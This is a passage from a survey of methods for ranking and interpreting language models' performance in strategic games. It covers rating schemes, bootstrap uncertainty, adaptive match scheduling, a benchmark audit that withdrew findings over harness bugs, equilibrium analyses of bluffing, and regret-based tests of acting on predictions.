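Voting methods ignore the margin of each win, so winning a task by one point counts as much as winning by fifty. They can still predict results well. Lanctot and colleagues used about 28,000 games to rank human players of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and conquest, then compared the rankings with the results of 3,000 other games. Copeland had the lowest error of the methods they tried, significantly lower than Elo's. A method can therefore predict accurately without protecting against copies, and vice versa.

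The choice depends largely on who controls the tasks. On a public site where anyone can submit prompts, protection against duplicate tasks prevents an easy form of manipulation. A company that knows which tasks its employees do can weight its results to match, whereas an equilibrium would not use that knowledge. With either method, evaluators can publish the weight of each task and recalculate the ranking without the heaviest one. If the leader changes, readers will know that the original leader's position depended on that task.

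## Stability of play and of rankings

A stable ranking should hold when more games are played, new players enter, the results are combined in another reasonable way, or the most influential task is removed. Stability of play is a separate property, meaning that no player would gain by changing strategy, as in a Nash equilibrium.

Stable play and stable rankings can each occur without the other. If two models play matching pennies perfectly, neither can gain by changing strategy, but whichever leads after 100 rounds does so by luck and may well be behind after the next 100. In Game Arena's chess tournament, most models could have gained a lot by playing better moves, yet the ranking barely changed when the games started from different openings.

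### Do models settle into an equilibrium?

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that certain agents approach a Nash equilibrium if they play the same game together for long enough. Each agent starts with a list of strategies its opponent might be using and a probability for each. After every round, it raises the probability of the strategies that predicted the opponent's move and lowers the others. It then samples one strategy according to these probabilities and plays a best reply to it. Kang calls agents "reasonably reasoning" if they learn this way and their replies eventually become close to the best ones, given what they believe.

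A fully rational player would weigh all the strategies on the list instead of drawing one. Kang uses the random draw because language models also produce their answers by sampling. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the draw costs an agent at most

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

compared with the best reply to the whole list, where $p_k$ is the probability of strategy $k$. An agent that is 90% sure of one strategy and gives 10% to another loses at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it loses at most 0.02.

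The proof for this procedure depends on four assumptions:

- The opponent's actual strategy is on the agent's list.
- The opponent's moves eventually rule out every strategy on the list that would pose a different problem for the agent from the real one.
- Every player follows the procedure and carries out the plan it selects.
- The game isn't one in which every player would do worse by openly committing to a single move than an opponent could otherwise force them to do. This excludes matching pennies, where anyone who announces heads loses every round and anyone who randomizes breaks even.

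Kang then shows that for any small tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is, with probability 1, a round after which the players' future play always stays within $\varepsilon$ of what some approximate equilibrium would produce. In that equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. The theorem doesn't predict how many rounds this takes or which equilibrium the players reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both constant defection and steady cooperation would satisfy it.

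The hardest assumption to accept is that the list includes the opponent's real strategy. Even a three-round prisoner's dilemma has millions of strategies, so a list short enough to use will usually omit the real one unless someone designs the list and the opponents together.

Kang also proves a weaker result for agents that only predict the opponent's next move and reply to it, as GPT-4 was prompted to do in some of Akata and colleagues' experiments. These agents ignore how a move affects later rounds, so they settle into an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. But GPT-4 and its human opponents cooperated slightly more often when GPT-4 predicted first, so a model with this prompt doesn't strictly behave like the agents in Kang's proof.

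In Kang's experiments, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, played five repeated games against each other, including the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes and a game in which a seller can pass off low-quality goods. The model either answered directly with its reasoning switched off, predicted the next move before choosing, or used the full procedure. Kang ran 20 matches of each game with each method. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds, after which there was a 75% chance of playing each further round.

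Kang reports that the results matched the theory. Predicting one move ahead was often enough to reach an equilibrium of the single round, but the full procedure was needed to sustain cooperation that depends on future rounds. This procedure also worked when the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy results.

This is weaker evidence about language models in general than the paper's title suggests. In the full procedure, the model picks the opponent's likely strategy from a short menu, and simulated play against that strategy determines the reply. Kang also designed the menus so that the opponent's moves would eventually contradict any wrong guess. The experiments therefore meet the most demanding assumptions by design. They show that a model in a suitable harness can reach an equilibrium, but not that the models in Affonso's ten-round games were approaching one.

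### When the score depends on the length of the match

If a model is still learning when the match ends, its average score depends on when the evaluator stopped. Take Akata and colleagues' battle of the sexes, in which a match pays 10 points on the player's preferred option and 7 on the other. Against the program that alternates between the options, three players would average these points per round:

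| | 4 rounds | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always picks its preferred option** | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| **Starts alternating in round five** | 5.0 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| **Alternates from the start but slips in one round out of eight** | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

A player that learns a good convention in round five can come second over ten rounds and first over a hundred. Both lengths are reasonable, but lengthening the match shifts the advantage from players that already know a good convention to players that can learn one.

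Playing more ten-round matches would reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't change the order, because the models start learning over in every match. In Game Arena's poker, the history restarts with each 100-hand episode, so the results measure how well models do in their first 100 hands against an opponent. The results might differ with 1,000-hand episodes.

When players know which round is last, the length of the match also affects their average score per round. Defecting only in the last round against tit-for-tat gains 2 points, which adds 0.2 points per round in a ten-round match but only 0.02 in a hundred-round match.

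Evaluators can check for these effects by reporting the average score for each part of a match. If the average levels off, the match was probably long enough for the score to be meaningful, but the players may still not be in equilibrium. In the table, the player who always picks its preferred option scores steadily, although it could earn 70% more by alternating. To test for an equilibrium, evaluators have to hold one player's strategy fixed and search for a better reply to it.

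### How much could be luck?

Even if every player's strategy is fixed, chance affects the results of individual games and therefore the ranking. The bootstrap is a common way to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose model A beats model B in 24 of 40 games. A computer draws 40 results at random from these 40, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some games appear several times and others not at all. One sample might contain 21 wins for A and another 27. After drawing 1,000 samples, the evaluator sets aside the lowest and highest 2.5% of the win counts, and the range of those that remain is a 95% interval for A's wins.

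Here the interval runs from about 45% to 75%. On the Elo scale, A's estimated lead is 70 points, with a plausible range of −35 to 191. For a whole tournament, the computer recalculates all the ratings for each sample.

Related results have to be resampled together. Hands in the same poker episode aren't independent because the models remember earlier hands, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resampled whole episodes. In the ten-game standings, counting each two-against-two team game as four separate results would narrow the average interval from 13.8 rating points to 12.7 without adding any information.

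Intervals also depend on which model is set to zero on the rating scale. In the chess tournament, DeepSeek V3.2 is set to zero in every sample, so its interval runs from 0 to 0. Its strength is as uncertain as any other model's, but that uncertainty appears in the other models' intervals.

Bootstrapping the difference between two models is more informative than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. When Plomecka and colleagues did this for their 39 models, they could separate 693 of the 741 pairs, but only 11 of the 38 pairs ranked next to each other. The intervals for the differences were about 20 points wide on average, so a lead of less than 10 points usually isn't enough to tell which model is better.

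### Cycles that disappear with more games

Too few games can also create false cycles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from their 31,472 Werewolf games. Samples of the full size averaged 0.047 cycles, so at most 47 of the 1,000 samples had any. Samples of only 1,000 games averaged 2.048 cycles.

Two cycles is still far fewer than chance would produce. Eight models form 56 groups of three, and if coin flips decided every pairing, on average a quarter of those groups, or 14, would be cycles.

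The full results contain no cycles, so the cycles in the small samples are due to chance. Someone who finds a cycle in a small tournament should play more games before switching to a rating method designed for cycles. If the cycle is real, as the one among the Go programs may be, it will still appear after more games.

A ranking can be unstable without any cycles, though. Suppose A beats B and C, and B beats C. If the result between A and B flips, the order becomes B, A, C, with no cycle. A cycle appears only if the result between A and C flips on its own, and luck is less likely to reverse that larger gap. In the full-size Werewolf samples, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's 95% interval still ran from second to third place, and GPT-5.2's from second to fourth.

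### A schedule that stops early

Playing the same number of games between every pair of models wastes games. In Game Arena's first chess tournament, 40 games were more than enough to show that Gemini 3 Pro Preview was better than DeepSeek V3.2, but too few to separate it from Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of models, from 55 pairs with 11 models to 741 with 39.

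Plomecka and colleagues' scheduler starts with a target number of games for each pair and lowers it when the order of the two models becomes clear. For each game, it fits a Bradley–Terry model to the finished matches and calculates its confidence in the order of models $i$ and $j$:

$$q_{ij} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\theta_i - \theta_j|}{\sqrt{V_{ij}}}\right), \qquad V_{ij} = C_{ii} + C_{jj} - 2C_{ij}.$$

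The top of the fraction is the estimated difference in strength, and the bottom is its standard error. $C_{ii}$ and $C_{jj}$ are the variances of the two estimated strengths, and $C_{ij}$ is their covariance, which measures how much their errors move together. $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which converts the ratio into a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Two models with equal ratings have a confidence of 0.5, and a difference of two standard errors gives 0.977. Matches against shared opponents also reduce $V_{ij}$, so the scheduler's confidence can be high even for two models that have rarely played each other.

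When confidence is above 0.95, the scheduler reduces the target from $T$ to

$$T_{\text{new}} = \left\lfloor (1 - x^3)\,T \right\rfloor, \qquad x = \frac{q_{ij} - 0.95}{0.05},$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With a confidence of 0.98, $x$ is 0.6 and $x^3$ is 0.216, so a target of 100 games becomes 78. If the models have played 60, the scheduler asks for 18 more, and if they have played at least 78 it asks for none.

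| Confidence | 0.95 or less | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | 100 | 99 | 93 | 78 | 48 | 0 |

The cube lowers the target more slowly than a linear reduction, which would already have cut it to 40 at a confidence of 0.98. The targets apply separately to each order of play, so a pair can play up to twice that many games. The scheduler updates the targets about every four minutes and can raise one again if later results reduce the confidence. A new model has no results, so it starts with the full target against every opponent.

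Stopping as soon as a lead looks clear could make some leads final that were only due to luck. Plomecka and colleagues call the rule a practical choice and warn against treating $q$ as an accurate probability. In their simulations, 99.87% of the pairs with a confidence above 0.95 were in the right order. But the simulations drew results from a Bradley–Terry model, so they didn't test what happens when that model fits badly.

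### Does it save games or just play fewer?

The ten-game standings took 147,015 matches, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 needed to meet every full target. In the two team games, Word Association and Coin Game, the scheduler counted each match as four results, one for each pair of opposing players, so its confidence estimates rose too quickly and it stopped too early. The other eight games took 61.9% fewer matches, so the error hardly affects the overall saving. Even if every scheduled pair in the team games had played its full target, the total saving would have been 53.3%.

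But the percentage depends on how high the targets were, and a 60% saving means only that 60% fewer games were played. A more useful test would compare the results with those from a schedule that spreads the same number of games evenly.

Plomecka and colleagues ran the scheduler on the recorded results of an earlier chess tournament, in which 18 models had played all 6,120 games of a full round robin. They fed it the results in 200 random orders, and it scheduled an average of 1,462 games per run.

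| | Adaptive schedule | Even schedule with as many games |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs ordered differently from the full tournament** | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| **Runs with the same top five** | 100% | 54.5% |
| **Typical error in a rating (Elo)** | 36 | 34 |

An even schedule needed about 60% of the full tournament's games to match the adaptive schedule's ranking. The adaptive schedule's ratings were no more accurate than the even schedule's, probably because it gave few games to lopsided pairs, and those games help determine the size of the rating gaps. Neither the adaptive schedule nor the full tournament clearly separated the top two models, which were only 6.7 points apart in the full tournament.

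This is good evidence that the scheduler uses games well when the aim is a ranking, although it comes from only one game.

### Choosing tasks as well as opponents

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* studies a broader version of this problem. In each round, an algorithm chooses a task and two agents, receives their scores and produces a new ranking. The researchers compare every ranking with the correct one and average the errors over all rounds, so algorithms that get close to the correct ranking early tend to have a lower average error.

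An evaluator may care only about the top $k$ of $m$ agents, so the error combines two mistakes:

$$\alpha I + (1-\alpha)K, \qquad \alpha = \frac{m-k}{m-1}.$$

$I$ is the share of the true top $k$ missing from the algorithm's top $k$, and $K$ is the share of pairs within the true top $k$ that the algorithm puts in the wrong order. Suppose A is the best of five agents and B is the second best, but the algorithm ranks B first, C second and A third. For $k = 2$, the algorithm's top two leaves out A, so $I = \frac12$, and the only pair, A and B, is in the wrong order, so $K = 1$. With $\alpha = \frac34$, the error is $\frac34 \times \frac12 + \frac14 \times 1 = 0.625$.

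Elo was consistently reliable in these tests, even though it has theoretical weaknesses and its batch version chose tasks and agents at random. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a method based on voting theory, did about as well as Elo on artificial data and significantly better on results from programs that play Atari games. Choosing tasks by proportional representation, so that the sample reflected the variety of rankings, helped when the agents' rankings on individual tasks were very different from the correct overall order.

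Plomecka and colleagues' scheduler treats each game separately, so it can't shift spending from one game to another. Because poker used 72.5% of their budget, a scheduler that could do this might save much more money. It would need to account for cost as well as uncertainty, since a 100-hand poker match costs far more than a game of Dark Hex.

### New entrants

Game Arena's pool grew from 23 to 39 models by November 11, 2026. The 16 new models needed 81,636 matches, whereas the full targets would have required 223,160. The scheduler assigned only 2,081 more matches between existing models that hadn't changed.

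Among the 15 models that had not switched to the updated harness, only 2 of 105 pairs changed order, and no model moved more than one place relative to the others. When the eight models that had switched are included, 34 of 253 pairs changed order and one model moved eight places. The new harness seems to have changed the ranking much more than the new opponents did.

Ratings were less stable than ranks. GPT-5.5's rating fell from 311 to 284 although neither the model nor its harness had changed, and the two 95% intervals (302 to 319 and 277 to 290) don't overlap. A bootstrap interval accounts for luck in the matches against a given set of opponents, but not for the effect of adding new ones.

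Plomecka and colleagues keep the scale comparable by holding the average rating of the 15 unchanged models constant. If they had kept the weakest model at zero instead, a new last-placed model would have raised every other rating.

### Combining the games

The pool played 29,932 poker matches and 28,326 bargaining matches, but 8,838 chess matches. If every match counted equally, poker and bargaining would provide 40% of the evidence for the overall ranking. Plomecka and colleagues instead weight each match by $1/N_g$, where $N_g$ is the number of matches in that game, so each game has a total weight of 1 and one chess match counts as much as 3.4 poker matches.

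They also tried six other rules and compared each ranking with the original one:

| | Pairs in a different order (of 741) | Largest move |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal weight for each pair of models** | 22 | 4 places |
| **Equal weight for each category of game** | 30 | 4 places |
| **Average expected win rate per game** | 22 | 3 places |
| **Average actual win rate per game** | 31 | 4 places |
| **Average rank per game** | 23 | 4 places |
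| **Equal weight for each match** | 20 | 5 places |

The choice of formula changes the ranking little. At most 4% of pairs of models change order, and five of the six formulas keep the same top four. The sixth, which weights by category, puts GPT-5.5 in fourth place instead of GPT-6 Astra.

All the rules use the same matches, so their agreement doesn't show that the ten games were a good choice. The five board games without hidden information make up half of the total weight, and adding another would raise their share to 55%. A clone-invariant method would fully protect against near-copies of a game, but none of these rules does. Leaving out any single game changes the order of at most about 26 pairs, but that is a mild test. Replacing several board games with negotiation or language games could change the ranking much more, since models' results in chess are only weakly related to their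 results in poker.

Missing results could also affect the rankings. Using only the results of the 26 models with ratings in all ten games changes the order of just 5 of their 325 pairs. The top three models aren't in this group because they have no poker rating, so their places could still change.

### One strength per model

Using an overall rating also assumes that a single number can describe how strong a model is in every game. The average gap between a model and an opponent is 235 Elo points in the individual games but only 92 on the overall scale. Models that are far ahead in one game are often behind in another, and the overall rating averages these differences away.

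As a result, the rating depends on the schedule. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model from the pool and adding it back with the adaptive scheduler. The top three models landed 61 to 71 points below their usual ratings, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which ranks near the bottom, landed 22 points above its own. Chance explains almost none of these shifts. The simulated scheduler stopped lopsided matchups after two games, so most of the evidence came from close matchups, which pulled the ratings toward the middle. If a single strength value described each model accurately, the choice of matches would affect how precise the ratings are but wouldn't systematically raise or lower them.

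The distortion is probably smaller in the real standings, where the most lopsided matchups averaged 6.9 games. But two leaderboards with the same models, games and harness could still have different ratings because of their match schedules. Separate ratings for each game reduce this problem and are more useful to someone who needs a model for one kind of task.

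## Audits and comparisons with people: what the scores measure

A ranking can be stable and still measure the wrong thing, for instance because the same harness error affects every game. To find such errors, researchers have to compare the models' original replies with the moves the harness recorded. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) made this comparison for their own benchmark a few months after publishing it, and withdrew most of their main findings.

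They had designed four games to measure different parts of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe or want:

| | What players do | Intended skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic Claim** | Claim a number, perhaps higher than their real one, and decide when to challenge the other player's claim | Bluffing and detecting bluffs |
| **Repeated prisoner's dilemma** | Exchange messages, then cooperate or defect | Building trust |
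| **Say the Same Thing** | Name words at the same time until they match | Finding common ground |
| **Text-Dixit** | Give a clue to one of six scenes and predict how confident the partner will be in guessing it | Judging what a partner can infer |

A sealed-bid auction, in which players learn nothing about each other, served as a comparison. Seven models played 1,855 games in February 2026, at a cost of about $80.

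### Empty replies that became moves

The harness limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. Some reasoning models reached the limit before answering and returned nothing. The harness's parser, which extracts a move from each reply, then filled in a default move without reporting an error.

When a model returned an empty reply in Strategic Claim, the default was to claim 1, which is never a bluff. Kimi K2 Thinking returned an empty reply on 1,274 of its 1,280 turns, and GPT-5-mini on 1,101 of 1,280. In the prisoner's dilemma the default was to defect, and it accounted for 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. Kimi K2 was mostly failing to answer, but the first version of the paper credited it with "strategic defection timing," because automatic defection does very well against opponents who keep cooperating.

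The auction's default was even more misleading. It was a bid of half the item's value to the bidder, which is the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no usable replies appeared to play perfectly. About 89% of Kimi K2's auction replies were unusable.

The errors also distorted the ratings of models that had answered properly. Easy wins against silent opponents raised those models' Strategic Claim ratings by 43 to 176 points, while the automatic defections lowered their prisoner's dilemma ratings by 116 to 144. Removing the invalid moves from Strategic Claim reduced the gap between the highest and lowest ratings from 626 points to 136, partly because the two lowest-rated models dropped out.

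The original headline result was a correlation of −0.95 between ratings in Text-Dixit and Strategic Claim, which suggested that models good at reading a partner were bad at outwitting an opponent. Only four models have enough valid moves in both games to test this, and their correlation is −0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to 0.85. Four models are too few to settle the question, because two unrelated rankings of four would match exactly or be exact opposites one time in twelve.

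*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports similar faults in a benchmark from 2024. Six parties negotiate over five issues, and each party has private scores for the possible outcomes. A deal succeeds if at least five parties, including two with a veto, reach their minimum scores. When a model left out a formatting tag, the software showed its private notes to the other players, and the benchmark counted this as the model leaking secrets. The scoring script also lowered one party's minimum by 10 points, which made success easier. If that party's final proposal was unreadable, the script scored an earlier one instead.

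Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found that the models' ranking changed from one negotiation to another, and concluded that the benchmark doesn't support an objective comparison. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each success rate comes from only 20 runs and so has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

### An equilibrium for a different game

In Strategic Claim, each player draws a number from 1 to 6 and claims that number or a higher one. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, or each player earns 1 if they tie. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim that reaches it. If the challenged claim was a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If it was honest, the challenger loses 2 points and the challenged player gains 2.

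The first version of the paper compared the models' bluff rates with an equilibrium rate of 0.340 for players holding 1, 2 or 3. But this target was calculated from payoffs the software didn't use.

The correct calculation starts with the challenger. If a claim is a bluff with probability $p$, a challenge gains

$$4p - 2(1-p) = 6p - 2$$

on average, which is zero when $p = \frac13$. If more than a third of claims of 6 were bluffs, everyone would challenge them and bluffing would stop paying. If fewer were, nobody would challenge them and more players would bluff. At equilibrium, then, one in three of these claims is a bluff.

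Pechon-Elkins and Chun solved the full game by computer and found an equilibrium with this property. A player holding 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player holding 2 claims 3 or 4 with equal probability, and everyone else is honest. A claim of 6 therefore comes from a bluffer with probability $\frac16 \times \frac12 = \frac1{12}$ and from an honest player with probability $\frac16$, so the share of bluffs is

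$$\frac{1/12}{1/12 + 1/6} = \frac13.$$

The same calculation works for claims of 3, 4 and 5.

The payoffs explain why players with 1 or 2 bluff and players with 3 don't. All claims from 3 to 6 are equally common in this equilibrium, so a claim of 6 earns 2.5 points on average from the comparison. Opponents challenge it with probability $\frac9{16}$, so a bluffer loses an average of 2.25 points to challenges and nets 0.25. An honest claim of 1 or 2 earns nothing, so bluffing is better. An honest claim of 3 also earns 0.25, because it ties a quarter of the time and nobody challenges it, so a player with 3 gains nothing by bluffing.

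Players holding 1 or 2 therefore always bluff, and players holding 3 never do. The bluff rate for these low numbers is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0}{3} = \frac23.$$

Over all six numbers it is one third, which happens to be close to the old target of 0.340. By the last two rounds, the bluff rate for low numbers was 0.515 among valid replies. The recorded rate was lower, at 0.344, because it included all the default moves, which are never bluffs. The first version presented the recorded rate's closeness to the old target as convergence to equilibrium.

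### A hidden ending and a game without winners

The first version described the prisoner's dilemma as having a random length with a known maximum, and compared the models with the backward-induction result of constant defection. But every game lasted 15 rounds, and the prompt gave only the number of the current round. Backward induction doesn't apply without a known last round, so the models' cooperation on 89% to 95% of their valid moves could be equilibrium play. An evaluator has to solve the game that the prompt describes, which may differ from the one in the code.

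Say the Same Thing had a simpler problem. Both players always received the same score, so every game was a draw and every model had a rating of exactly 1500, no matter how well it played. The first version took the equal ratings as a sign that all the models had mastered the game. They may well have, but the evidence for that is that they matched in 99.6% of the 264 games with only valid replies, usually in the first round.

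### The effect of rewording the rules

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also described Strategic Claim in three ways: the original narrative, a formal academic description and a bare list of payoffs. Two models played ten games against themselves with each version. These are their bluff rates when holding 1, 2 or 3:

| | Original | Formal | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
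| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The first version had reported a bluff rate of zero for both models under both new wordings. The analysis read the history of play from a field that the reworded games didn't save, and treated the missing data as zero.

With the original prompt, Claude Haiku appears to bluff seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. With the other two prompts, GPT-4o-mini bluffs slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance. A score based on distance from equilibrium would change just as much, because GPT-4o-mini goes from 59 percentage points below the two-thirds target to within two points of it. Any single score for how much GPT-4o-mini bluffs therefore applies to only one prompt. Testing several wordings and publishing the range of results would show readers which comparisons hold across prompts.

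The experiment doesn't show which words mattered, because the new prompts both left out the word "bluff" and its worked example and added a list of the claims available in each round. The experiment also covers just two models, and OpenAI has since retired one of them, GPT-4o-mini.

### Distance from equilibrium as a measure of skill

Even with the right equilibrium, an average can hide bad play. Over the whole benchmark, Claude Haiku bluffed on 73% of its low numbers, close to the equilibrium rate of 67%. The equilibrium is to always bluff with a 1 or 2 and never with a 3, but Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3. The five models with valid data matched the equilibrium in only 29% to 56% of their individual decisions.

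Quantal response models are a more forgiving alternative. They assume that players choose better options more often but not always:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda U(a')}},$$

where $U(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$. A player with $\lambda = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a very large $\lambda$ almost always picks the best option, so it is tempting to read $\lambda$ as a rationality score. GPT-4o-mini, the model that bluffed least, had the highest value in Strategic Claim (1.11), and Claude Haiku had the lowest (0.53).

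These values are hard to interpret. Pechon-Elkins and Chun acknowledge that they still calculated $U$ from the old, incorrect payoffs. Doubling all payoffs would also halve $\lambda$, and changing a model's temperature can have much the same effect as changing $\lambda$. A constant bluff rate for each model predicted its decisions in new games at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response model did. The benchmark thus shows large differences in how often models bluff, but provides no good evidence that strategic reasoning explains them.

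A more basic objection is that a good player should depart from equilibrium play when the opponent is weak. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin*, Yang (2025) tested whether models do this in a game based on an old Chinese story about a horse race. Each player has seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7, and races each horse once. The faster horse in each race earns a point, tied horses earn half a point each, and the player with more points wins.

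Racing the horses in random order is an equilibrium strategy. Whatever order the opponent chooses, each of their horses meets a random one, so both sides can expect 3.5 points. A player who uses this strategy can't be exploited, but can expect only to break even against the worst player in the tournament.

Language models are bad at producing random numbers, so Yang's harness offered each model a randomly chosen horse every round, which the model could use or ignore. This separates the decision to randomize from the ability to do it. The score uses a model's choices to estimate the odds that it was mostly following the suggestions rather than ignoring them. In the first round, taking the suggested horse multiplies those odds by 4.6, and choosing another multiplies them by 0.4.

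Each pair of five models from 2025 played ten races under each of three prompts. The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, rarely randomized, even when the prompt said that random choice was the equilibrium. Doubao tended to race its fastest horses early. The stronger models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) randomized against each other when given this hint, but they stopped randomizing against the weaker models and won.

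The stronger models were therefore furthest from equilibrium when they were winning most. Ten races per pair is a small sample, and the score doesn't detect when a model shuffles its horses without using the suggestions. Still, the game itself shows that distance from equilibrium can't measure skill on its own, since players who exploit weak opponents and players who are easy to exploit are both far from it.

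An equilibrium strategy is more useful as an opponent. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their betting games exactly and found that the strongest models broke even against equilibrium play, while weaker ones lost. This test catches blunders well, but breaking even doesn't prove that a model is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses Rock also breaks even against an equilibrium opponent. A separate experiment tested exploitation more directly by showing models the opponent's program, which raised their winnings by about 0.7 chips per game.

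### Predicting a move and acting on the prediction

Another option is to compare a model's score with the best possible score against its actual opponent. The difference is called regret:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^* - r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the model's payoff in round $t$ and $r_t^*$ is the payoff of the best strategy against that opponent.

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) use regret to argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken. These benchmarks typically tell a story and ask what a character believes or will do. The researchers call the ability to answer such questions literal theory of mind, and distinguish it from functional theory of mind, the ability to choose well given how others behave. People who can predict an opponent usually act on the prediction, but a language model might not.

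Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, so random play has a regret of 1 point per round.

| | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 70B Chat** | 92.1% | 0.86 |
| **Mixtral 8x7B** | 96.7% | 0.54 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B)** | 63.7% | 0.07 |
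| **Simple learning program** | 97.4% | 0.08 |

Llama 2 soon learned to predict its opponent's moves but hardly used these predictions when choosing its own. Its near-random play was close to equilibrium, so it would have scored well on a measure of closeness to equilibrium despite ignoring an obvious weakness in its opponent's play. GPT-4 showed a similar gap between prediction and choice in Akata and colleagues' battle of the sexes. The newer Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 with the basic version of a prompt that gave it the opponent's next move in advance.

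DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the table, had the opposite problem. It played almost perfectly but predicted poorly when asked, so a prediction test can overestimate or underestimate how well a model will play. It did badly against an opponent that reacted to its moves, though, with a regret of 0.91 per round compared with 0.22 for the learning program.

Riemer and colleagues answer several objections. They agree that AI systems should aim for equilibrium in a closed system of AI agents, but point out that models mostly deal with people, who don't play equilibrium strategies. They also accept that prediction may be enough for a model that only advises, though even an adviser is more useful if it can recommend an action. They defend the word "broken" because high scores could lead someone to let a model act on its own. The word still seems too strong, since a prediction test can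 measure prediction well even though its results shouldn't be treated as evidence about choices.

Later researchers have largely accepted the distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls it the knowing-doing gap, and *DialToM* (2026) describes newer benchmarks on which frontier models track mental states but fail to act on them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives the example of coding agents that rarely ask for clarification when instructions are vague, and adds that people often fail in similar ways. The rock-paper-scissors results come from much older models, so they don't show how large the gap is now.

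### Predicting what people do

A model that plays games well may also be a poor guide to how people play them. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of open-weight models. Each pair consists of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, which the developer trained further to follow instructions and give answers people approve of.

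The researchers showed the models 10,050 decision points that people had faced in repeated games or multi-round negotiations. They recorded the probability each model gave to the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject," and checked which model in each pair had probabilities that correlated better with what people did. They then repeated the comparison with one-shot games and lotteries. They excluded pairs in which neither model predicted well.

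| | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining** | 75 | 4 |
| **Persuasion** | 32 | 4 |
| **Negotiation** | 25 | 1 |
| **Repeated prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes** | 81 | 13 |
| **One-shot games** | 14 | 57 |
| **Choices between lotteries** | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 to 22 in the games with several rounds, but lost in the other two settings. The same change appears within bargaining games, where aligned models did better in the first round (61 pairs to 32) and base models did better from the second round onward (82 to 4).

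Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment training makes models predict how people should behave more than how they do. This helps in one-shot games, because people's choices are fairly close to equilibrium and aligned models' predictions are closer to it than base models'. In longer games, people retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, and the raters who score answers during training may not approve of that behavior. The prompt format doesn't explain the result, since base models still won about five to one when both received the same prompt. General damage from training doesn't explain it either, since aligned models would then have lost in one-shot games too.

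The win counts overstate the strength of the evidence, because the 120 pairs come from only 23 families and related models tend to share strengths and weaknesses. The median advantage in correlation was 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for the largest in bargaining, but only 0.04 to 0.11 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes. Alignment may also make probabilities more extreme, which could lower the correlation even when a model ranks the situations correctly. In the multi-round games, the people were playing against language models, mostly without knowing it.

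The finding is a warning for anyone who uses a chat model as a substitute for human opponents. One possible remedy is to tell the model explicitly how people depart from ideal reasoning. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, did this with equations from psychology and economics. In one of them, a person's odds after seeing evidence are

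$$(\text{prior odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta}.$$

An ideal reasoner has $\alpha = \beta = 1$. Suppose a juror starts with even odds of guilt and hears evidence that is nine times as likely if the defendant is guilty. An ideal reasoner ends up 90% sure. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds rise only to three to one, and the juror is 75% sure.

Large models could follow such equations from a prompt in simulated trials based on old London court records. Small models often couldn't, but extra training reduced their errors by 26.5% on settings they hadn't seen. These tests measure whether a model follows the equation it was given, not whether the simulated jurors reach the same conclusions as real ones.

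### Correlations with other tests

Another way to find out what game scores measure is to compare them with scores on tests of narrower abilities. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models on two large question sets (MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard), the dialogue games from clembench, and a series of tests adapted from psychology.

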